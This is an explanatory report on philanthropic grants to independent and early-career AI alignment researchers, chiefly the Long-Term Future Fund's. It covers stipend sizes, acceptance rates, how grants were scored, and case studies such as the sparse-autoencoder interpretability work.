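# What funders learned from grants to independent and early-career alignment researchers

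## Who funds independent and early-career alignment researchers

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. It ranges from mathematical theories of goal-directed agents to experiments on working language models. Many of those experiments are in interpretability, which studies a model's internal activity to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Many alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities or research non-profits. Others are independent researchers who have no employer and are funded by grants, often for six months at a time. Some people at the start of their careers also take grants to learn the field before they look for a job in it.

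Since about 2018, a handful of philanthropic funders have supported independent and early-career alignment researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund made most of the publicly recorded small grants, and its managers wrote more about their decisions than anyone else did. Much of what outsiders know about this funding therefore comes from that fund.

### Why people work outside organisations

One reason is a shortage of jobs. In a public Q&A in December 2020, managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) agreed with a questioner that even entry-level posts in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence against a candidate. One manager estimated that most safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30 per cent a year while mentoring new staff properly. He expected growth at that pace to overtake the supply of talented applicants in three to seven years, and saw grants to individuals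 as a stopgap until then. Employers are also wary of candidates who might turn out either excellent or useless, because dismissals hurt morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A funder can take that risk for a few months, after which the candidate has some work to show.

Some researchers prefer to work outside institutions. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund disagreed about whether this was wise. Some thought that academic incentives distort research, while others thought that most people do better work inside an organisation. By December 2024 the fund was also arguing that AI companies shouldn't be the only ones paying for technical safety work. The companies already pay for a large share of it, and researchers who hope for a job at one of them may hesitate to criticise that company.

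### What the grants pay for

The basic form of funding is the research stipend, which covers a person's living costs for a fixed period while they work on a project. The Long-Term Future Fund's November payout report (2020), a published list of its grants for the period, lists $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy to develop a mathematical theory of alignment. It also lists $44,668 for Lee Sharkey to spend the year before his PhD working on methods for monitoring AI systems as they run.

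An upskilling grant is a stipend for learning, with little or no research expected at the end. It often doubles as a transition grant, a one-off payment to help someone change field. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 post *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes fictional but representative cases, including a $7,500 grant to support a physics PhD student for four months while moving into AI safety.

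Funders also pay for degrees. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind research engineer, received up to $150,000 from the fund for tuition and living expenses during a three-year PhD at Cambridge, because he had applied too late for university funding. An anonymous PhD student received up to $40,000 because the university's pay was too low to cover a new laptop. Computing can cost more than any stipend. When the same managers launched the ARM Fund, a sister fund for AI risk alone, its *Grants* (2023) page listed past awards that included $200,000 to equip David Krueger's alignment group at Cambridge. Funders also provide seed money for the first months of a new organisation or programme. One early recipient was SERI MATS, now MATS, which pairs trainee alignment researchers with experienced mentors. MATS later became a main source of applicants, and the fund said in 2024 that more than two-thirds of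 each cohort usually applied to it for money.

### The funders

**The Long-Term Future Fund** ran from 2017 until August 2026, when its successor launched, according to the EA Forum page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). It was part of EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. The money came from individual donors and larger funders, with about 40 per cent coming from Open Philanthropy up to 2023. The fund usually supported individuals or very small projects without charity status. It also funded work on pandemics, forecasting and other long-term concerns, so the totals above include more than its alignment spending.

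**Open Philanthropy**, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is much bigger. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, date its work on AI safety to 2015. It mainly supports organisations and academic groups, and a Long-Term Future Fund manager remarked in 2020 that it very rarely gave less than about $300,000. It funded individuals chiefly through separate programmes for graduate study, self-study and career exploration. Independent researchers with technical projects had few ways to get funding from it. An Open Philanthropy employee wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a question session hosted by Zhang (2023), that it had no open call for such work at the time and one full-time grantmaker on technical safety. It later issued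 a $40 million call for technical proposals.

**The Survival and Flourishing Fund** has made grants since 2019, mostly to organisations and largely with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Lightspeed Grants, which opened in 2023, used the same allocation method, the S-Process, in a faster round open to individuals. Funders have distributed more than $100 million through the S-Process, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

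**Manifund**, which also dates from 2023, is a website where applicants post public proposals and donors choose which to support. Some of its money goes through regrantors, who each receive a budget from a donor and decide for themselves how to award it. There were 16 regrantors in August 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers saw two drawbacks for applicants: no funder was obliged to read their proposals, and they couldn't keep any part of them private.

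The four funders' opinions about who deserved support were never independent. Bergal's *Long-Term Future Fund: December 2021 grant recommendations* records that the fund received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund at the end of 2021. The fund's chair worked at Open Philanthropy, and one of its former managers became a Manifund regrantor. In 2023 EA Funds took steps to separate itself from Open Philanthropy, partly so that people would feel freer to disagree with the larger funder. So when two of these funders backed the same person, the second grant was weaker confirmation of the first than it might seem.

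### How the Long-Term Future Fund decided

From 2021, a recent graduate who wanted six months' pay to study interpretability could apply by form at any time of year. Staff first rejected applications with no real bearing on the long-term future, such as a request from an animal shelter. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 825 applications over eleven months. Staff rejected 153 at this first stage, and managers approved 159 of the remaining 672.

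Her application passes screening and goes to one manager, the principal investigator. The manager has another job, often in AI safety, and works for the fund three to ten hours a week. The manager reads the proposal and any earlier work, may interview her, and asks people who know her or her subject. Their opinions can decide the outcome. Oliver Habryka, who handled Kosoy's application in 2020, wrote that he had not fully understood her research agenda and had relied on strongly positive opinions from researchers at two institutes and several independent researchers.

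The manager then scores the application from −5 to +5, where 0 means no impact and a negative number means harm. Colleagues may add their own scores. The fund approves the application if the average reaches its funding bar, which was 2.5 in late 2020, 2.0 in the period before November 2022, 2.5 again until July 2023, and 2.9 that August. (The procedure was once looser, and in its April round the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) combined independent votes with discussion towards a consensus.) Approved applications go through legal and other checks, a stage that the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* page also describes, before the fund pays the grant. The grantee later files a progress report on how she spent the money. The managers examine her work in detail if she applies for a renewal, but otherwise they may review it only informally or not at all.

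A manager explained in 2020 that averaging allows "an excited minority" to make a grant that most of the committee would turn down. Some invented scores make the effect, and its limits, easier to see:

| Scores | Average | Bar at 2.0 | Bar at 2.5 | Bar at 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5, +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2.6 | funded | funded | rejected |
| +5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
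| +5, +2, +2, +2, −3 | 1.6 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| +5, 0 | 2.5 | funded | on the line | rejected |

In the top row, four of the five managers score the application below 2.5, so it would fail a majority vote at that bar, but its average score passes. The enthusiast still needs colleagues who are at least lukewarm, because the grant fails if the other four all give it zero or if one of them thinks it harmful. With only two people scoring and a bar of 2.0, a +5 is enough even if the other score is 0.

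Small panels were not unusual. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023) that by then a single manager looked at most applications and Bergal gave a second opinion. For much of the period with the most grants, the outcome depended heavily on which manager received the application.

### Hits-based giving

The scoring rule fits a broader approach called hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that many grants will fail because a few very successful ones may justify the whole. One manager used this reasoning to argue for paying newcomers to test their fit for AI safety. If the person turns out to be good, the fund has in a sense "paid for a whole lifetime of high-quality AI safety research". If a funder awards twenty stipends of $50,000 and nineteen lead nowhere, it has spent $1 million on the twentieth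 person's career, which may still be cheap. This reasoning holds only if that person would not have become a researcher without the grant, and nobody can observe that counterfactual directly.

A funder who thinks this way has good reason to let one convinced manager prevail over four doubtful ones, since a project with a large possible payoff can look odd to most people. But the scores were poorly suited to finding such projects. Managers used them mainly to judge whether an application was above or below the bar, and scored clear cases less carefully. A scale that stops at +5 also can't distinguish a grant that might be ten times as good as the usual one from one that might be a hundred times as good. In 2020 one manager suggested reviewing the grants on which scores had diverged most, to learn whether the fund should follow consensus or back anything that excited a single manager.

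Not everyone inside the fund thought it lived up to the idea, either. One manager complained in 2020 of pressure to make safer grants, and believed the fund had lost much of its expected value as a result. Another thought the fund was close to risk-neutral, and noted that about twice as many people complained that it took too much risk as complained that it took too little.

### Growth from 2020 to 2023

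In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year from March 2022 to March 2023, by Bergal's figures, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The share of applications funded rose from 16 per cent to 30 per cent.

This was because the fund had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, had the institutional money from the end of 2021, and for part of the later period had a lower bar than in 2020. Money was then short between May 2023 and March 2024, when 19.3 per cent of applicants succeeded. A person funded in mid-2022 had therefore faced a lower bar than one funded eighteen months later, and any comparison of how grantees turned out has to allow for that.

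Staffing grew far less than the workload. In September 2023, a participant in Zhang's question session estimated that the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff handled some 250 grants a year, which left little time to guide grantees or check on them afterwards.

### What the funders published

Grant databases are the most complete source. They list the recipient, the amount and a line about the purpose, which is enough to study the size of grants and often their length, but they rarely record the results. Some grants are also missing. From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees with $1.41 million between them asked the fund to leave them out of its public reports (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*).

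The longer payout reports also give a manager's reasons for each grant, written when the grant was made. These are good evidence of what the fund hoped for, but they tend to favour the grantee, because managers showed each text to the grantee before publication. The head of EA Funds said in 2020 that he thought some of the April 2019 grants had been poor, but he declined to name them for fear of harming the recipients. The lack of published failures is therefore only weak evidence that the grants went well. The fund stopped requiring detailed write-ups after its report on 2021, when the number of applications grew too large.

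Estimating how often grants succeed requires judging their results afterwards, and few such evaluations exist. The fund's managers did not think it worthwhile to examine every small grant in detail. They also made no formal forecasts when they awarded the money, so an evaluator has to decide afterwards what would have counted as success. Outside assessments usually have a different purpose. The evaluation mentioned in Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* helped that organisation decide whether to rely on the fund, which depends more on the grantmakers than on any one researcher.

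Descriptions of borderline applications, such as those in the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, give the clearest view of marginal grants, those just above or below the bar. The fund fictionalised the cases to protect applicants, and in its August 2023 post it blended several real applications into each example, so nobody can trace what happened to the people in them. It was also asking for donations when it published these descriptions and its 2024 case for its own existence. Programme terms, the conditions a funder sets in advance, record what it intended to pay for and for how long.

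The remaining evidence is what grantmakers have said in question sessions and in reviews of their own operation. Their views on whether people can do good research alone are opinions formed by reading hundreds of applications, and the grantmakers contradicted one another. Their accounts of delays, turnover and overwork deserve more trust, because they were describing their own shortcomings and had little to gain by exaggerating them.

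## How large the grants were and how long they lasted

The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports from April 2019 to March 2024 contain enough data to calculate the average grant size and, for some periods, an applicant's chance of getting a grant. In the table, the mean is the total paid divided by the number of grants, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Period | Total paid | Grants | Mean grant | Approved, after screening | Approved, all applications |
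|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $875,150 | 21 | $41,674 | – | 23% |
| August 2019 | $415,697 | 13 | $31,977 | – | – |
| November 2019 | $466,000 | 15 | $31,067 | – | – |
| 2020 (three rounds) | about $1.3 million | 34 | about $38,000 | – | 16% |
| May 2021 | $1,650,795 | 27 | $61,141 | 26% | 19% |
| July 2021 | $982,469 | 18 | $54,582 | – | – |
| August to December 2021 | $2,081,577 | 34 | $61,223 | 54% | – |
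| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million | 327 | about $37,200 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5,363,105 | 141 | $38,036 | 23.7% | 19.3% |

Two of the acceptance rates are reconstructed from application counts in one source and grant counts in another. In *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (2021), Asya Bergal, posting as abergal, counted 13 grants from 91 applications in April 2019, a rate of 14 per cent. But the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants for the same total, which makes the rate 23 per cent. For spring 2021, Bergal counted 129 applications, 33 of which failed screening, and the fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists 25 grants from that round.

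The totals cover organisations as well as individuals, and subjects other than AI. A few large awards can also raise the mean substantially. In the second half of 2021, the fund paid $305,000 for a summer research fellowship, $250,000 for a software developer's salary and $250,000 for one student's biology degree (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, 2021). Without those three, the mean for the period drops from $61,223 to about $41,000.

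The best available figure for grants after March 2024 is an average of about $42,000, calculated from EA Funds' lifetime total. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its grants to be below $150,000 and plans to publish a breakdown by size every quarter.

### What one alignment researcher received

The itemised list from Zhang, Parikh and colleagues is a better guide to individual pay. It covers 128 of the 141 grants made between May 2023 and March 2024, with a line or two on each. Fifty-six of these are stipends of stated length for one person to do technical alignment research or learn how to do it. (That count involves some judgement. It leaves out AI governance, tuition, and grants with no stated length.)

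The median stipend was about $32,300, and the middle half ranged from roughly $12,500 to $48,000. The median length was six months, and the median rate was about $6,200 a month. Twenty-six stipends lasted exactly six months, 25 were shorter, five lasted a year, and none lasted longer. Funders have since argued over whether such grants should last more than a year.

| Grantee | Award | Length | Per month | Yearly rate |
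|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Mathwin | $28,325 | 6 months | $4,721 | $56,650 |
| Nicky Pochinkov | $71,695 | 12 months | $5,975 | $71,695 |
| Logan Smith | $40,000 | 6 months | $6,667 | $80,000 |
| John Wentworth | $200,000 | 12 months | $16,667 | $200,000 |

Mathwin, Pochinkov and Smith were working on interpretability, and Wentworth was developing a theory of the abstractions that minds and AI systems form. Pochinkov's award was nearly twice the size of Smith's, but it had to last twice as long, so it came to less per month. Smith had been receiving $40,000 every six months for two years.

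Thirteen grantees asked the fund to leave them out of the list. They received $529,819 in total, about a tenth of the money paid in the period. Their average of roughly $40,800 is close to the mean for all grants, so the omission probably doesn't distort the overall figures much, although nobody outside the fund can tell how many of the thirteen were alignment researchers. Apart from the missing results, a more serious gap is that the list gives only the sums awarded. The fund didn't publish what applicants asked for or needed to live on, so a researcher on $4,721 a month may have been comfortable or may have been using up savings.

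Earlier grants of a similar size often covered longer periods. Six of the 21 grants in April 2019 were for $30,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists $30,000 for Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to do AI safety research for about a year and a half, or $1,667 a month, and $23,000 for Stag Lynn to spend a year building technical skills. Habryka (2019) lists $43,000 for Vojtěch Kovařík, a mathematician, to spend a year moving into AI safety. Few entries from 2019 give a length, so this comparison rests on a handful of cases.

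Bergal reported that the average request rose from about $50,000 in April 2019 to about $80,000 in spring 2021, and the median rose from $25,000 to about $50,000. Some applicants wanted money for larger projects or longer periods, but Bergal also saw a marked rise in the yearly pay that individuals requested.

### Why the awards differed

Seniority explains the largest stipends. Wentworth received $30,000 in 2019, when he was new to the field, and $180,000 for a year's work in September 2022. The $200,000 award followed in January 2024. High scores from the fund's managers didn't raise the amount on their own, since it started from the budget in the application. In May 2021, four of the six managers gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score, and the grant was for $35,000.

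Location also affected grant size, because the fund took local wages into account. The list seldom includes a grantee's location. One exception is Iván Godoy, who received $6,000 ($1,000 a month) in April 2023 for six months of full-time study and research, with plans to start a research group in Buenos Aires.

Some low figures are for part-time work. In October 2023, Aidan Ewart received $7,929 for six months of part-time interpretability research. A second grant in March 2024 provided $23,159 for four months to extend a MATS project, raising the monthly rate from $1,322 to $5,790. In other cases the grantee had a second source of income. Vanessa Kosoy's second grant, $100,000 over two years, covered half of a stipend. The other half came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment.

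A grant could be expensive when it replaced lost salary. The fund paid Aryeh Englander $100,000 to make up for income lost by working half-time at a Johns Hopkins laboratory while doing a PhD (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021).

Tuition can take up most of a grant. Cole Wyeth received $50,000 for a year of a PhD at the University of Waterloo, and about two-thirds of it went on fees. An anonymous student received $115,000 towards a master's degree at New York University. The largest of these grants went to Amon Elders, who received $250,000 for a PhD in Britain because most of the usual funding there was closed to foreign students.

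Computing costs varied even more widely. Joshua Clymer needed $1,500 to rent processors for one paper. Yuxiao Li's $45,000 grant included a $35,000 stipend and $10,000 for computing. The largest grant in the 2023–24 list, $275,000 to an anonymous recipient, paid for a stipend, computing and contractors to build an interpretability platform.

These factors leave much of the variation in grant size unexplained. In March and April 2024 the fund gave five people four months of funding each to continue projects from MATS. The smallest award was $15,075 and the largest was $62,150, and the published descriptions don't explain the difference.

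### How the fund set stipends

The fund published its method in 2023, in an appendix that Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, wrote for the report by Bergal and colleagues. A manager first estimated what the applicant would earn in a similar industry job in the place they planned to work, then compared about 70 per cent of that figure with the request. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. Otherwise, the manager considered changing it based on the applicant's record and other factors. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount. The method was a rule of thumb, used mainly for new and unproven grantees.

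For an engineer who could earn $150,000 a year locally, 70 per cent is $105,000 a year, or $52,500 for six months. The fund would have granted a six-month request for $50,000. The manager would probably have cut a request for $80,000 and might have raised one for $30,000, but Parikh wrote that the fund was more likely to lower a high request than to raise a low one. An applicant who didn't know the going rate could therefore end up well below 70 per cent.

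Many grantees probably asked for less than the 70 per cent of salary that the rule allowed. The median of $6,200 a month comes to $74,400 a year, which is 70 per cent of a salary of about $106,000. Parikh justified the size of the fund's grants partly by noting that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. Seventy per cent of $400,000 is $280,000, and no individual alignment stipend in the 2023–24 list comes near that. Either the typical grantee could have earned much less than $400,000 elsewhere, or people were asking for less than the rule allowed.

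Oliver Habryka, who used the same 30 per cent discount, explained it as a compromise. He thought low stipends would lose talented people to industry, while high ones would attract people who wanted easy money and little supervision. He also thought that self-employed people should be paid 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, because they buy their own health insurance and pay taxes and overheads that employers normally cover. By that measure, $74,400 for an independent researcher is worth about the same as a salary of $53,000 to $62,000. But after the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to the same causes, Habryka had begun to wonder whether the fund should pay much less and accept losing some talented people.

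Adam Gleave, another manager, had approached the question in 2021 by pricing an hour's work. He was considering extra money for PhD students who already had a small stipend, and guessed that $20,000 a year would free up two to eight more productive hours a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. For a typical junior AI safety researcher, he would be "very excited" to pay $50 an hour, mildly in favour at $100 and inclined to refuse at $200, although he might go four times higher or lower for a particular person. The median stipend of 2023–24 was lower than these figures, at about $36 an hour for a 40-hour week. The two prices aren't quite comparable, since Gleave was pricing extra hours from people who had already won a PhD place, and many stipend holders were still finding out whether they could do research.

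In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund estimated that $1 million would pay for roughly ten person-years of work, at about $100,000 each. Split between its two main purposes, the money would support five to ten people in training or changing career and two to five full-time independent researchers. The 56 stipends from 2023–24 cost somewhat less, at about $2.0 million for 306 months of work, or $79,000 a year, partly because some of those months were part-time. At that rate, $1 million would have paid for nearly thirteen years. The fund had also been moving away from beginners towards people in mid-career and people with some training, who cost more.

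### Why the acceptance rate halved

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund approved 50.0 per cent of applications that passed screening, but over the next eleven months it approved only 23.7 per cent. Its monthly spending fell from around $760,000 to $488,000. A rush of new applicants did not cause the lower approval rate, since the fund received about 69 applications a month in 2022, 90 in early 2023 and 75 after that.

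At the end of 2022, less money was available for long-term causes in general, and the fund raised its funding bar. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants made earlier that year. The fund itself then ran short of money. It was spending about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and on 3 July it had $992,870 left. It put on hold about 40 per cent of the applications above its bar, those with the lowest ratings, intending to approve some if donations came in. It raised the bar again that August.

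Those two figures are enough to account for the fall. If managers approved 50 of every 100 applications under the old bar, the higher bar would cut that by 28 per cent, to 36. Holding back 40 per cent of those would leave about 22, close to the actual rate. This estimate is rough, because the 50 per cent already includes some months under the higher bar and the fund later paid some of the grants it had put on hold.

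Staff also screened out a smaller share of applications, 19 per cent in the later period compared with about a quarter in the earlier one, so the managers probably saw more weak proposals. Even so, the approval rate for all applications fell by nearly as much, from 37.4 to 19.3 per cent. The fund also became stricter about interpretability, on the grounds that other funders and employers were now supporting it. That would have mattered to many alignment applicants, though Zhang and colleagues described it as a mild to moderate change.

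The shortage eased when Open Philanthropy offered to give two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. Donors had used up the offer by 21 December 2023, according to EA Funds. By the spring 2024 report, the bar for grants was back to about its early 2023 level, and some proposals that the fund had narrowly rejected in the autumn would have passed.

The shortage may also have affected researchers who received grants. Seven alignment researchers had individual stipends of known length in both of the last two reports, and five of them received less per month the second time. Pochinkov's rate fell from $8,333 to $5,975, and Garrett Baker's from $8,000 to $5,833. Smith's stayed the same and Wentworth's rose. The fund never announced a general cut in stipends, and some of the five may simply have moved somewhere cheaper or asked for less.

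## What funders reported about individual grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's lists show the size of each grant but seldom its results. The fullest exception is a set of seven write-ups in the report on May 2023 to March 2024, in which Zhang and colleagues gave the reasons for each grant, the managers' doubts and, in most of the research cases, what the grantee had produced. Four of the seven concern alignment research or training for it. Individual write-ups can show that a grant sometimes works, and suggest how, but success rates have to come from whole rounds of grants.

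### A master's degree

Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards nine months of tuition for a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, where he planned to do technical research useful to AI governance. The managers knew that he had earned top grades as a Stanford undergraduate, taken six graduate-level courses, done internships in alignment, and started and led the university's alignment group.

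Some managers doubted the research directions Mukobi proposed, but decided that this mattered little in a grant for building skills. They were also unsure whether master's degrees were worth funding at all. They settled the question by comparing him with MATS graduates close to the funding bar, who might have received the money instead. They thought he was more self-motivated than the median MATS graduate and better at working out strategic directions without help. They also thought a degree carried less personal risk than independent research, because universities offer more social support and better safeguards for mental health, especially to master's students. But he might get less mentoring in alignment than someone extending a MATS project.

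In a progress report, Mukobi wrote that the grant had let him spend time on coursework and research instead of part-time jobs. He produced several publications, and four of the six PhD programmes he applied to accepted him. He finished in March instead of June, so he didn't need the full amount.

His account suggests that without the grant he would have taken the same degree and worked on the side. If so, the grant paid for research time, and the publications are the result most plausibly due to it. The PhD offers are weaker evidence of the grant's effect, because American programmes usually take applications around December, three months after the grant began, so admissions committees were probably judging much the same record that had persuaded the fund. The fund never reported how the MATS graduates it had in mind for comparison turned out.

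### Computing for one experiment

Joshua Clymer asked for $1,500 to rent processors. He had worked on communications and on building the AI safety field, but this was his first technical project. He wanted to know whether a model that learns to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on hard ones, where its supervisors can't check the answers. His proposal used a method called sandwiching, in which a non-expert supplies the training data and then an expert who can recognise a correct answer evaluates the model.

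The managers liked the low price, thought the question important and tractable, and recorded no doubts in the write-up. Clymer and his co-authors published a paper and a benchmark, a set of test tasks that other researchers can reuse. They found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, don't learn by default to score answers on whether they follow the instructions. The reward models gave higher scores to answers in the style of internet text.

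This is the clearest of the four cases, because the grant paid for one defined experiment, which produced an answer. The $1,500 covered only the paper's hardware costs, and there is no indication in the write-up of who paid for the researchers' time. Clymer might also have found such a small sum elsewhere. But the fund was risking very little, since Mukobi's grant would have paid for 27 experiments at this price.

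### Turning finished research into papers

The third case began in March 2023, when the fund gave $115,411 to a team of five led by Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher it had supported since 2020. The team was working on activation addition, which steers a model by adding a chosen set of numbers to its internal activity while it runs. The team published its results as blog posts. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid then received $40,000 to turn the research into academic papers with outside writers.

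The managers thought the research was good. They wanted academic reviewers to criticise it and more machine-learning researchers to take an interest in alignment. They also saw the outside writers as an experiment, since senior alignment researchers could publish more papers if someone else did the rewriting. Their main doubt was whether the research could do harm, because better steering makes language models more useful commercially and so might speed up the development of more powerful ones. Zhang guessed that the fund had made the right decision, but added that managers often found such cases hard to reason about.

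In the previous payout report, by Bergal and colleagues, Oliver Habryka regretted the formal style of Turner's earlier work on why AI systems might seek power, because it had led readers to overestimate the strength of the results. Habryka still counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years, though he disagreed with much of the research's direction.

By the spring of 2024, the $40,000 grant had led to two preprints, but Zhang believed that neither had yet appeared in a conference or journal. The grant was meant to lead to conference publication, so it had apparently not yet met its goal. The grant for rewriting the research was about a third the size of the grant for doing it. The write-up contains no evidence on whether more academics read or tested the work as a result.

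### Logan Smith, Hoagy Cunningham and sparse autoencoders

The fund's most prominent research success in this report came from people it had been paying for some time to do other things.

| Date listed | Grantee | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Logan Smith | $40,000 | Language-model tools to help alignment researchers |
| September 2022 | Logan Smith | $40,000 | How rewards in training shape a system's values |
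| October 2022 | Hoagy Cunningham | $20,000 | Preventing hidden messages in interpretable representations |
| October 2023 | Logan Smith | $40,000 | Sparse autoencoders |
| October 2023 | Hoagy Cunningham | $35,923 | A paper on sparse coding, and later research |

Smith's six-monthly stipends totaled about $160,000 over two years, according to Zhang. The 2024 write-up still describes the stipend as money for language-model tools, although the result it highlights is the work on autoencoders. Cunningham's second grant was partly for drafting a paper, but the paper came out in September 2023, the month before the grant's listed date, so the fund was presumably paying for work already under way.

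A sparse autoencoder is a tool for interpreting a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Activations are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept would then correspond to a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns would overlap.

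The autoencoder is a small second network that looks for those patterns. It has a dictionary of candidate patterns, called features, and learns to rebuild each activation from as few of them as possible. Training minimises this quantity:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the rebuilt copy, and c lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term grows when the copy is inaccurate. The second grows when many features are active at once, and α sets its weight. If training goes well, only a few features are active for any given word, and a person can say what each one stands for.

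In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tried this on two small open models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. One feature they found was active mainly on apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's".

To assess features in bulk, the team had GPT-4 write a description of each one from sample text. They then measured how well a language model could predict from the description when the feature would be active in other text. The features scored better on average than single neurons or patterns from older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. In another test, the team edited features to change which name the model used to complete a sentence, and needed fewer edits than with a standard alternative.

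The Long-Term Future Fund supported Smith, who appears on the paper as Logan Riggs. Open Philanthropy supported another co-author, Robert Huben, and MATS, which had itself received $316,000 from the fund in June 2022, helped Cunningham. The paper therefore can't be credited to any single grant. The record does show the value of letting researchers change subject. Neither Smith nor Cunningham had proposed autoencoders in the earlier grants on the list, and a funder that held them to their original plans might have prevented the result.

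### How much the independent work added

On 4 October 2023, within weeks of the independent paper, a team at the AI company Anthropic published similar research in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The team used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of the independent team said they believed both groups had followed an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and two colleagues, and regarded the overlap as a form of replication. Sharkey, an earlier grantee of the fund, also co-authored the independent paper.

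Zhang described both groups' work on autoencoders as some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety, who Zhang said did not work at Anthropic, read a draft and strongly disagreed. This person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable than the independent paper because it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on the method, whereas the independent paper was inconclusive. Zhang found the criticism plausible but not overwhelming, and acknowledged lacking the technical knowledge to judge it.

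The critic's concern about the evidence was reasonable for someone who had read only the independent paper, because its results in the last layer were weak. If Anthropic was going to publish anyway, the independent paper contributed only what it added to Anthropic's, which could be little even if the paper was good and cheap.

Still, the independent team showed similar results in models with several layers, whereas Anthropic had studied a model with only one. Because two groups reached the same method separately, it was also less likely that either had been misled by a quirk of its set-up. Three years later, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, credited both papers with establishing that the method yields useful features. The shared citation suggests that researchers didn't forget the independent paper once Anthropic's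 was out, though it doesn't make the contributions equal.

The stipends may also have helped Anthropic. Zhang believed that the company later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) lists Cunningham as an author of a post on training autoencoders. Some of the grants' value may therefore come from the researchers' later work, regardless of which paper mattered more.

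### What researchers now think of the method

In 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. By October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues had reviewed 138 studies of the method in language processing. But results since early 2025 have been mixed.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect known concepts inside language models. They occasionally performed best on a particular dataset, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a task closer to practical safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests when the requests differ from the training examples. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers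 that learn from labelled activations. In response, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. The two studies share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they are not fully independent.

Defenders of the method argue that these tests measured the wrong thing. *Position* (2025), which favours using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, argues that the negative results all come from tasks in which researchers already knew what they were looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a probe if the target is known, and considering an autoencoder for exploration or for comparisons across many questions. Researchers at Anthropic still use the method, and a post in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called it "a valuable tool".

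According to the 2026 survey, autoencoders in several settings got similar interpretability scores whether the model under study had learned anything or had random components. The independent 2023 paper relied heavily on scores of this general kind, so its evidence that the features reveal how a model works is weaker than it first appeared. Zhang's 2024 praise now looks right about the research's influence but too confident about its value for safety. The same caution applies to Anthropic's version, and the finding doesn't settle which paper contributed more.

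### The higher bar for interpretability grants

Before these disappointing results, the fund had raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that includes autoencoders. Support from other funders and employers was growing, and the fund credited this largely to recent advances, some by its own grantees. The managers also wanted to encourage technical work on other approaches. They remained broadly optimistic about interpretability and kept funding it. In April 2024, for instance, Sviatoslav Chalnev received $40,000 for six more months of independent research, and Danielle Ensign received $60,000 to extend a MATS project.

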